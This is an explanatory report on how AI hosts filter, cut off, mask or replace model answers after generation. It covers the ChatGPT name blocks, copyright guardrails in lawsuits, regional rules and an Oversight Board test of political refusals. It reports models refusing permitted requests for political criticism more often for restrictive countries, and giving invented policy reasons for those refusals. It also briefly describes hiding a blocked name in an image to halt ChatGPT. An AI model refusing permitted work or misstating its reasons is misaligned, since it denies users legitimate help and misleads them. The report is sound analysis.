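# Transparency duties for AI hosts that alter model outputs after generation

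## How a host can change an answer after the model has written it

A host, also called an inference provider, is a company that runs an AI model and delivers its answers. Some hosts trained the model themselves, as Google and Anthropic did. Others, such as the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, also run models that other companies trained. Either kind of host can stop an answer, cut it short, replace it with a standard message or remove words from it, so the user may not receive the text the model wrote. The host may do this for safety, in response to a copyright owner's complaint, under a court order, to comply with one country's rules, or to follow its own policy.

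Transparency duties require hosts to disclose the changes they make to a model's answers, whether to users, businesses that build on the model, a regulator or the public. Social media companies have faced similar demands for years because they remove what people write. But unlike someone whose post is removed, who knows what it said, someone who receives an altered answer has usually never seen the original and may have no reason to suspect there was one.

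The *raw output* is the text as the model produced it. The *delivered output* is the text the user sees. An *intervention* is any act by the host that makes the two differ. The *deployment layer* is everything the host puts between the model and the user: filters, routing, hidden instructions and the interface.

### The path of one answer

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for companies that build apps on the Azure cloud, traces a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" from start to finish. An input filter first checks the user's words before the model runs. It rates the request safe in the categories of hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and lets it through. If the request had failed this check, the host would have returned an error and the model would have written nothing. That would have been an *input block*, which counts as an intervention even though no raw output exists.

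Next, the host, or the company whose app the user has open, adds hidden instructions before the user's text, often to set a tone or rule out topics, and the model processes both together. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so nobody can inspect the finished answer until the model has generated the last token. An output filter checks the text as it accumulates or once it is complete. If the host stops the answer at this point, this is an *output block*. Any text that isn't blocked goes to the interface, the page or app that displays it, where code can still hide or remove words.

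According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the filtering system is down or too slow, and the only sign is an error message in the response. So an unaltered answer has not necessarily passed a filter.

### Why text can appear and then vanish

Most chat products stream answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that a filter that judges only complete answers either lets harmful text reach the user before the host withdraws it or delays the whole answer until the check is done.

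AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two ways Amazon's cloud division lets customers filter an answer as it streams. By default, the host checks each chunk of text before sending it. In asynchronous mode, the host sends each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. If the check finds a problem, the host blocks later chunks, but the earlier ones have already been sent. Microsoft offers the same choice. When Microsoft (2023) announced its asynchronous filter, only approved customers could use it, because users might see harmful passages before the filter caught them. Customers can now turn it on themselves.

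In the lyrics request, the song's opening words go out token by token until a message covering characters 65 to 1,056 flags the text as matching protected material, and the stream stops. By then, nearly a thousand characters have gone out, which is about the maximum delay Microsoft guarantees. Removing them from the screen is the app maker's job, and Microsoft advises app makers to write code for it. If the app has that code, the lyrics disappear; otherwise, they stay on display. The host does the same thing in both cases, so a host that logs only its own stop signal cannot tell which output the user got.

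Faster filters catch harmful answers sooner, but a user could still read the opening passage before the filter catches it. Li and colleagues trained a monitor that scores each token as the model produces it. It caught more than 80 percent of harmful answers within the first 30 percent of their tokens.

### Kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the host does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
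| Cutting off | Delivers the beginning and stops | An answer that ends abruptly |
| Replacing with stock text | Discards the answer and sends a fixed message | A short message, possibly worded like a refusal |
| Retracting | Removes text already on the screen | Words that appear, then disappear |
| Deleting a passage | Takes out or masks some words and delivers the rest | A placeholder, a gap, or nothing unusual |
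| Rewriting or summarising | Delivers new wording in place of the model's | A fluent answer with no visible seam |

One product can do several of these. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes two options for the customer. "Block" replaces the whole answer with a preset message, while "mask" keeps the answer but replaces a person's name with the tag {NAME}. Masking is not available in asynchronous mode, presumably because the host cannot mask words it has already sent. Masking also skips text that the model passes to another program, so if the model gives someone's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes in unmasked.

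A deletion can be much less obvious than a tag in curly brackets. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, an add-on for websites, replaces any text between two markers in the stream with a safe message and lets the rest through. Retraction, which removes text already shown, is easier to notice, at least for anyone watching the screen. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, documents several chat services doing this. Rewriting is the hardest to spot. A mild and common form is the summary of a model's reasoning that some hosts show instead of the reasoning itself.

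### Refusals, earlier changes and fallback

A *refusal* is a response in which the model declines a request, as it learned to do in training. The text "I can't help with that" is then the model's raw output, which the host has not changed.

The industry's terms blur the difference between a host blocking an answer and a model declining to give one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses "refusal" for three things. If a classifier (a smaller automated system that labels text) stops an answer, the response carries the value "refusal" in its *status field*, a machine-readable entry for how and why generation ended. If a request fails a validation or copyright check on the way in, the app receives an error code. If the model itself declines, the response is ordinary text with no special mark, even though this is the only one of the three cases in which the model refuses. Google helpfully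 has separate codes for safety, recitation and block lists, but it defines each with the words "the model stopped generating", although a filter stopped it. Microsoft's sample error for a rejected prompt reads "The response was filtered", although there was no response.

A host can also influence an answer before the model generates it. It can modify the prompt by adding instructions or altering the user's words, or it can steer the model, which means adjusting its internal state to make some content more or less likely. The raw output then already reflects the host's changes, so comparing it with the delivered output does not reveal them.

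In a *fallback*, the host passes a blocked request to a different model and delivers that model's answer instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setup in which the response names the model that answered and marks the handoff. If the answer is streamed, the handoff can happen partway through, and the fallback model continues from the first model's partial text. Later questions in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies carry no handoff marker because no model declined that turn, so the app maker has to check the model's name and the usage record to find out that the fallback model answered.

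Fallback and changes made before generation do not edit a finished text, so they matter here only where a disclosure rule must treat them like edits. Otherwise, a host could avoid the rule by moving its instruction from the output filter to the hidden prompt.

### Filters and thresholds

A hypothetical host might deliver 2,000,000 answers a day and alter 6,000 of them, or three in a thousand. It might alter 4,800 for safety, 900 for copyright, 240 because they contain a blocked name and 60 under regional orders.

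A host can block names with just a *block list*, a fixed list of names or phrases. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives profanity and competitors' names as typical entries. The filter looks for exact matches, so the same text always gives the same result and the host can identify the entry responsible. But it can't distinguish between people who share a name, a weakness seen when certain personal names made ChatGPT break off its answers.

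Copyright filters compare the output with a collection of known text. Microsoft has one filter for song lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web content, and another for code from public repositories. Owners can ask Microsoft to add their text, so a block may result from a third party's request.

Most safety filters are classifiers, which give each answer a score. The host or its customer sets the score at which the filter blocks an answer. Google's filters score both how likely an answer is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, the blocked answer scores 0.95 for likelihood but only 0.43 for severity. By default, Microsoft blocks answers from medium severity upwards, while Google leaves its configurable filters off for recent Gemini models.

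Suppose a classifier scores ten answers. The four harmful ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. Among the six harmless ones, a factual report of a forklift accident gets 0.85, two others get 0.60 and 0.35, and the rest score 0.10 or less.

| Threshold | Answers blocked | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

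No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the accident report scores higher than two of the harmful answers. Li and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real text by varying how many harmful tokens their monitor had to count before it stopped an answer. As they raised the number from one to ten, the share of justified stops rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent.

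Those percentages overstate how well the monitors would work in service. Some 44 percent of the answers in their dataset were harmful, whereas nearly everything an ordinary host delivers is harmless, so even a small error rate would wrongly block many answers. Their largest monitor flagged about 2.3 percent of the harmless test answers. At that rate the invented host would wrongly stop some 46,000 answers a day, more than nine times its entire count for safety. The test set was full of provocative prompts, so the real figure would probably be lower. Production systems can do far better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system against jailbreaks (prompts crafted to defeat a model's safeguards) that stops 0.05 percent of live traffic, which would be 1,000 answers a day here. To save compute, Anthropic runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only suspicious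 exchanges to a stronger classifier.

### Who does the filtering

The *developer* trains the model. A cloud host runs it, a reseller or router passes requests to one host or another, and an app maker builds the product that the user opens. One company may fill all four roles, but often four different companies do, and each can filter the text. A router can add its own check. With Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, for example, a gateway between the app and the model sends the chat text to Microsoft's safety service, whichever company's model is answering.

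In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, JDA (2026) described an engineering firm's in-house assistant for searching the firm's files on workplace accidents. Searches for forklift cases failed because the cloud's violence filter mistook factual incident descriptions for violent content. The error message was "ErrorBodyStreamBuffer was aborted", which looks like a network fault. This is one customer's account, but it shows an app maker who didn't want the block having to work out that another company's filter had caused it.

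Researchers have to separate a model's own behaviour from the host's filters. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds after switching off both clouds' extra filters. With those filters off, the models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments or leaders in countries that punish such speech, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. An app built on one of those models inherits that behaviour and adds the cloud's filters on top.

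In early 2025, the newsletter Interconnected published a much smaller test, using two questions about Chinese politics and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Both models answered both questions when run on a laptop. On the developers' own services, DeepSeek declined both and Qwen returned an error on one. On a European cloud, Qwen answered both and DeepSeek declined one. This is weak evidence, since the test had only two questions and possibly compared different versions of the models, but the results are what one would expect if the host does much of the filtering.

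No single party sees every change to an answer. A developer that publishes its model for download never sees the traffic. A cloud host can't see what happens to the text after it leaves its servers. Text from the cloud host looks like raw output to a router, even if the host has already masked a name in it. The app maker gets at most a status field, and only if everyone upstream passes it on. A truthful count from any one party can therefore miss most of the changes.

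### Asking the model why it stopped

If an answer breaks off and the user asks the model why, the model's reply is not evidence of what happened. Google's filters are separate programs from the model. When one blocks an answer, it clears the text and, in Google's words, "does not provide any feedback to the model." The model has only the conversation that the app sends back with the next question, in which the blocked answer is missing or survives as a fragment, and it generates a likely-sounding explanation from that. After a classifier stop, Anthropic tells app makers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the conversation, so even the original question may be gone.

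Models' explanations for their own refusals are also unreliable. The Oversight Board found that models asked for a flyer against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman cited a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same model would write the flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles, and as far as the researchers could tell, no such policy existed.

A host could add a note to the conversation whenever a filter acts, and the model could then repeat that note correctly. The evidence that the filter acted would be the host's note, so anyone who needs it should ask the host.

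## Name blocks and legal takedowns: what to record about each one

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever a conversation involved the name David Mayer. Within days they had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Journalists asked OpenAI, which developed and runs ChatGPT, for an explanation, but it gave a specific reason for only one of the six names.

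### What users saw

According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt brought up "I'm unable to produce a response" and "There was an error generating a response", and then the chat ended. Entrepreneur reported that users could only regenerate the answer, which produced the error again. Neither message mentioned a block, a complaint or a person.

The filter evidently checked the model's output as well as the user's words. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the error, although the prompt did not contain the name. The cartoonist Ted Rall later found that his own name also triggered it. In *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, he describes asking whether there were any left-wing political cartoonists named Ted. ChatGPT answered that there were left-wing cartoonists, and then the error appeared.

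The best evidence that the block sat outside the model is that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, or in the Playground, its test site for developers (Ars Technica, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, 2024). A model trained to avoid the names would presumably have avoided them there too.

A name filter doesn't explain everything that Rall saw. When he asked ChatGPT who had won an award that he won in 1995, it named another cartoonist, which Rall counts as part of his erasure. A filter that stops a response at a name can't substitute another. The model may have been wrong, as it was when it described a trip to Uganda that he never took.

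### What OpenAI said

OpenAI told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. ChatGPT could write the name by 3 December. A New York Times article, republished by Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, reports that the tool flagged it to protect privacy. OpenAI spokesperson Metin Parlak said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but would not discuss individual cases. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names or the questions The Independent raised in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

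Reporters had to infer why the names were blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of claiming to know the reasons when it was guessing like everyone else. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from OpenAI's settlement with Hood in April 2023, and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. OpenAI hardly answers anyone, so its silence is weak confirmation. The evidence for why a name was blocked is strongest for Hood and almost non-existent for Faber.

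| Name | What is documented | What reporters or users inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica met the block in mid-2023. | OpenAI kept its promise by blocking the whole name. |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim and a newspaper article to support it. He wrote about this in April 2023 but did not sue. | His public complaint led to the block. |
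| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | He says he did not ask for a block and doesn't know the reason. | His writing on AI led to it. |
| David Faber, CNBC presenter | Only the block itself. | He made a privacy request, or ChatGPT had invented something about him. |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data-protection expert | In 2023 he explained on X how to use European law to get ChatGPT's data about him deleted. | OpenAI answered a deletion request with a block. |
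| David Mayer | OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. | It meant a late Manchester theatre professor whom watch lists had confused with a Chechen rebel, or the heir David Mayer de Rothschild. |

No simple rule fits these cases. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would write his name. The New York Times cites work by Turley and Zittrain in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but 404 Media got no errors when it tried the names of other authors cited in the suit. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, suggests that everyone on the list has one thing in common, which is that false stories were told about them. Nobody has documented such a story about Zittrain or Faber.

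Zittrain studies how companies and governments control the internet, and has lectured on the "right to be forgotten", under which people can make search engines drop certain links about them. In an article for The Atlantic, which Rall quotes, he wrote that ChatGPT "appears to release a guillotine" when someone enters his name. He told The New York Times that he had noticed the block some time earlier and didn't know why it happened, though few people are better placed to work out the reason.

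It is unclear whether any of the blocks still stand in December 2026, because the latest dated test is from April 2025. In that test, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT about Turley and repeatedly got the familiar error. Rall reported the same month in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that his name was also still blocked. One of his readers got the error, but when the reader then asked about himself, ChatGPT described Rall, so the filter may not have worked consistently even then.

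### Why hosts block a name instead of correcting the model

A model generates likely sequences of words from patterns spread across its parameters, the numbers set during training, so it has no file on Brian Hood that an engineer can correct. Retraining is expensive, and the new model can generate a different false story about him.

ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to his complaint to a regulator, he asked OpenAI to stop this and OpenAI told him it was impossible. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI offered only to block the data on certain prompts. The group objects that the error would still be in the system, which matters for the rights to erasure and correction under European law.

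A name filter costs little, is quick to add and works however the user phrases the question. A filter for one false statement would have to recognise it in every paraphrase. According to Ars Technica, Hood had objected only to the false statements. But blocking his name also kept ChatGPT from producing the true statement that he was the whistleblower.

Web search is one documented alternative to blocking a name. ChatGPT told a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed this false claim with true details such as his home town. OpenAI later made ChatGPT search the web when someone asks who a person is, and the privacy group noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT then stopped repeating the false story. The group still filed a complaint in March 2025, arguing that the false data might remain inside the model. noyb (2025) lists the case as pending, with the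 Irish regulator in charge.

The legal threat behind a name block may be weaker than the block suggests. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT, asked to summarise a real lawsuit, invented an accusation of embezzlement against him (Tedone, 2026). In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. That was only one American court, and a host must also consider Australian and European law. But even a weak claim costs the host money to defend, while most of the harm from a name block falls on other people.

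### How many blocks hit the wrong person?

A name block also affects other people who share the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. A filter for "David Mayer" also catches David Mayer de Rothschild, even if the entry was meant for someone else. Strangers can exploit the filter too. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped ChatGPT by hiding the name in faint lettering in a picture of an equation. Ars Technica also suggested that a website owner might put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

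The invented host blocks 240 answers a day because of names. Suppose its list contains ten names, each added after a complaint. Eight are unusual and two are common, and each group accounts for half the blocks. The blocked answers are about the complainant 95 percent of the time for the unusual names, but only 25 percent of the time for the common ones.

| Names on the list | Blocks a day | About the complainant | About a namesake |
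|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unusual names | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Two common names | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 240 | 144 | 96 |

On these assumptions, 40 percent of the blocks stop answers about namesakes, nearly all because of two entries. The total depends heavily on the guess about common names. It would be 54 blocks a day if 60 percent of those answers were about the complainant, and 114 if only 10 percent were. These figures count answers rather than people, so they rise each time a user presses "regenerate" and gets another blocked answer.

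Most of the remaining 144 blocks may be unnecessary too. If one in twenty of those answers would have repeated the false claim, the host blocks 240 answers to stop about seven that repeat it. The host could avoid some unnecessary blocks by blocking a common name only when a second word, such as "mayor" or "bribery", appears nearby, though it would then miss some false claims.

The host can measure the share of name blocks that concern namesakes instead of guessing it. If staff read a random 200 of the week's 1,680 name blocks and noted whom each was about, they could estimate that share to within about seven percentage points. The host would need to keep the blocked text until staff had read it.

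### Copyright filters and what the complainant can check

Disputes over song lyrics have led to more formal arrangements. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging among other things that its model Claude reproduced their lyrics. They also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The two sides resolved part of that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Judge Eumi Lee signed it on 2 January 2025, which made the agreement enforceable as a court order.

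Anthropic promised to keep its existing "guardrails" and to apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of new models. It may change them if the changes do not "materially diminish" their efficacy. The publishers can notify Anthropic in writing if Claude still produces their lyrics. Anthropic must then investigate and either say in detail when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly. This notice procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit.

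The publishers can therefore type prompts, see whether lyrics come out and demand a written answer if they do. The agreement does not give them a test set, an error rate or access to logs. It also does not define "materially diminish" numerically, so the two sides would have to argue over how well the guardrails worked before. The public can check even less. Barcott (2025) points out in *What Anthropic's deal with music publishers does and doesn't do* that nobody outside the case knows what the guardrails are.

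The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) deals with Anthropic's demand that the music publishers hand over undisclosed prompts, settings and outputs from their investigation. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later request for judgment, in which it argued that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs at issue. A complainant has to trigger the filter to test it, and the host may then argue that the complainant caused the infringement.

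A dated record would also have helped in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic. The publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. Both could be partly right if Anthropic had a weak filter before the suit and a strong one after it. The court heard arguments in October 2026 and had not ruled by the 24th. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge was frustrated at a hearing because she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

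On 11 November 2025, a Munich court largely upheld claims against OpenAI by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, over lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA won an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a further claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed wrongly. It held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs because simple prompts had been enough to produce them, according to the press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. In California, Anthropic is arguing that users are responsible for outputs, not the company.

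The Munich order also covers stored copies of the lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the models themselves contained the lyrics, and it forbade OpenAI to reproduce them or store them on infrastructure in Germany. An output filter can keep the lyrics out of answers, but the stored copy remains, much as a name block leaves a false story in the model. Conventus Law suggests that compliance may require filters together with licences or retraining. The case is now before a higher court in Munich, so the ruling is not final.

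GEMA can repeat its simple prompts and look for the nine songs. If no lyrics appear, GEMA still can't tell whether OpenAI removed them from the model or filtered them out of its outputs. GEMA's right to information might help, but German courts usually grant this right so that a claimant can calculate damages, and it need not cover how a filter works.

In both cases the complainant checks whether the filter lets too much through, but users have no way to check whether it blocks legitimate text, such as a review that quotes two lines of a song or an old hymn with a familiar opening. Music publishers have no reason to complain if some of the invented host's 900 daily copyright blocks are mistakes.

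### The record for each block

A host needs one record for each rule it adds, whether the rule covers a name or a catalogue of songs. The event log, with one entry for every answer the rule affects, can then refer to the record by number. Here are two invented records:

| Field | Name block | Lyrics filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requester type | Private person, through a lawyer | Music publisher |
| Legal basis | Defamation complaint; no court ruling | Agreement signed by a judge |
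| Scope | Exact name; outputs only; chat app only | Publisher's lyrics; inputs and outputs; all products |
| Territory | Australia | Worldwide |
| Start date | 3 March 2026 | 2 February 2026 |
| Expiry date | 3 September 2026 unless renewed | End of the lawsuit; yearly review until then |
| Reviewer | A member of the legal team, with the date of approval | A member of the legal team, with the date of approval |
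| Appeal route | Form for the person named, namesakes and users | Written notice for the publisher; form for users |

The *requester type* field needs a "nobody" option. Zittrain says he never asked for the block on his name, and OpenAI attributed the block on Mayer's to a tool. If the form requires staff to choose a type of complainant, they will record a request even when nobody made one.

The *legal basis* field should distinguish between a court order, an agreement, an untested complaint, a privacy request and the host's own policy. Policy needs its own entry because it can change without any outside event. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT had begun declining to imitate named authors, although OpenAI's published specification for its models had no such rule for text. This may be a refusal the model learned in training, but if a filter is responsible, the record should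 list "own policy" and the date.

Under *scope*, the record should list the products a block covers as well as the blocked words. OpenAI's name blocks covered ChatGPT but not the API, so they could not stop an app built on the API from repeating a false story. Someone who had accepted a block as the remedy would want to know that. *Territory* is a separate choice. Hood is Australian and Scorza is Italian, yet American and British reporters encountered both blocks. If OpenAI blocked Scorza's name because of a European deletion request, it applied the block to people in countries where European law gave him no right to deletion.

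An *expiry date* forces somebody to look at the block again. The block on Turley's name had been in place for more than a year when he wrote about it, and it was still there four months later. The *reviewer* should check how many other people share the name before approving or renewing the block. When a tool adds names automatically, the record should identify the tool and the person responsible for it.

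The *appeal route* has to be open to people who never complained. Turley says OpenAI never contacted him. Rall emailed the company and got no reply, and when he tried to log in to ask for help, he found that it had also blocked his account. A namesake is even worse off, because the error message doesn't explain what they could appeal.

### Protecting the person who complained

Some complainants will not want any of this published. If a chatbot has called a man a criminal, a public entry that puts his name next to the word "defamation" does little for him, and quoting the accusation repeats it. The Independent reported that users had warned of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

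The host can publish the reason without the name. The public version of the first record above might read: "Private person, defamation complaint, one name, Australia, expires September 2026." The host keeps the name and the disputed statement in a restricted file for the reviewer, an auditor or a court. It could send the redacted version to Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests. The host can give a broader region if the redacted version would still identify someone because it is the only Australian entry.

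The message on the user's screen should be vaguer than the record. A user who has just typed "Brian Hood" knows which name caused the block, so the words "defamation complaint" would reveal that somebody had complained about a statement involving him. Anyone could run thousands of names through the service and compile a list of complainants. The host should instead tell the user that it limits what it writes about some people for legal or privacy reasons, and that a block does not mean the person requested it. A reference number would let a namesake appeal without learning who complained.

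OpenAI's silence about its name blocks did not protect everyone on the list. Users identified six names within days, and news outlets retold the false stories about Hood and Turley to explain the errors. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a conspiracy forum, where many people theorised that the name referred to the Rothschild heir. Silence may have worked better for people whose blocks went unnoticed, and outsiders don't know how many names were on the list.

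The objection also assumes that the complainant wants the block. Turley and Rall both complained publicly about false statements, then complained publicly about having their names blocked. Rall had hoped that his first article would get OpenAI to fix the problem. Before adding a name, a host can ask the complainant whether they would accept a narrower filter and what the host may publish about the reason.

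## Regional rules and government demands

The invented host alters 60 answers a day under regional orders, the smallest group in its count. Such an order binds the host in one country, but the host often has some choice about whose answers it filters. It can apply the rule to users located in that country, to everyone, or to anyone who writes in the country's main language.

### Location, language or everyone

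To filter by location, the host estimates where the user is, usually from the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). A VPN makes this estimate wrong by routing traffic through another country. Location is harder for cloud hosts to estimate because requests often reach them from the app maker's server. If that server is in Dublin and the user is in Ankara, the request appears to come from Dublin. The host must also maintain and test separate rules for each country. Users in other countries still get the full answer, but they won't learn that it differs elsewhere unless somebody compares the two versions or the host publishes the rule.

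Applying a regional rule to all users is easier for the host, which then needs only one filter and no location data. Training the model to decline also affects all users, because the host can't turn off the training for particular countries. In both cases, users abroad lose text that is legal where they live, and they may see no sign that a foreign law is the reason.

A language filter doesn't need location data either, but languages don't follow national borders. A filter on Turkish text affects Turkish speakers in Berlin and misses someone in Istanbul who writes in English. Answers can also differ between languages without any filter, so a softer answer in one language doesn't show that the host intervened. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in Nature in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. The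 English answer was that China is not generally considered one, while the Chinese answer was that this depends on the definition. The researchers attributed the difference to training text that governments had influenced, and found no evidence that any government had set out to change chatbots' answers.

Suppose all 60 of the invented host's regional blocks come from one order, which the host applies by location. People in the country covered by the order receive 40,000 of the host's 2,000,000 daily answers, including 32,000 in the national language. Another 20,000 answers in that language go to people abroad, who ask about the banned subject as often as people in the country do. Everyone else asks about it a tenth as often.

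| Rule applies to | Blocks in the country | Answers missed there | Blocks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users located there | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The national language | 48 | 12 | 30 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0 | 321 |

If the host applied the order to everyone, 84 percent of the blocks would affect people outside the country that issued it. The first row overstates how well location filters work, because it assumes the host always knows where the user is.

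Search engines have long limited removals to one country. After three requests from Australia's online safety regulator, Google delisted nine web addresses from its search results in Australia, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Search engines can identify a web page by its fixed address, but a model writes a new answer each time, so an AI host has to turn a government's order into a rule for identifying future answers. The host can easily make that rule broader than the order.

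Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, has faced several kinds of regional restriction. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan, among others. These were public replies on X, each with its own address, so they could be hidden in Turkey like any other posts. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether because people were using it to undress others in photographs.

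X then announced two restrictions. It stopped all users worldwide from having the Grok account edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in jurisdictions where this is illegal. The announcement did not list those jurisdictions, so it was little help to users who wanted to know which law had led to a request being blocked.

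### What China requires of AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also bans terrorist content, obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information.

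Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report to the authorities. These duties apply to both the deployment layer and the model. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

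A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 sets numeric thresholds for these duties. It calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of another 500 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a service that refuses everything political would fail.

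The Measures don't require a service to tell users that it stopped an answer. They do require a complaints channel, but this is of limited use to people who don't know that an answer was stopped. Researchers have measured the resulting blocks in Chinese chat services from outside.

The Measures apply only in mainland China, but a model trained to satisfy them keeps that training wherever it runs. The Oversight Board used Google's cloud to prompt two DeepSeek models for opinions on China's leaders and institutions. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's clear opinions were favourable, as were 84 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. However, the Board's main experiment found that models from American companies can also tend to avoid criticising governments that punish criticism.

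### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 it sent them requests from an Australian address, through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders, offices, institutions and governments in ten jurisdictions, and repeated each request five times. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

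The Board counted flyers that praised their target or were neutral as refusals, so the refusal rates of 14 percent for the permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent for the restrictive ones include these flyers. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, it estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The gap appeared only in requests for critical material. Models refused to give opinions 41 percent of the time for both groups, and refused nearly all requests for violent material.

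Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 59 percent about restrictive ones. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 0 and 30 percent. GPT-5.2 refused both at about the same rate (23 and 24 percent), and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

The Board saw only the outputs, so it could not tell whether training, company policy or filters caused the gap. A model might refuse to criticise the Thai king because it learned from news reports that doing so is dangerous, because general safety training made it wary of anything that sounds risky, or because its developer told it to avoid certain rulers.

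The Board had switched off the cloud platforms' optional filters and received no moderation codes, so those filters are unlikely to explain the results. A filter run by the developer could still return ordinary-looking text, such as Llama's frequent "I can't help with that." But Google was running Llama and the two DeepSeek models from published weights, so Meta and DeepSeek probably were not filtering the outputs themselves. Training is the most likely cause for these three models.

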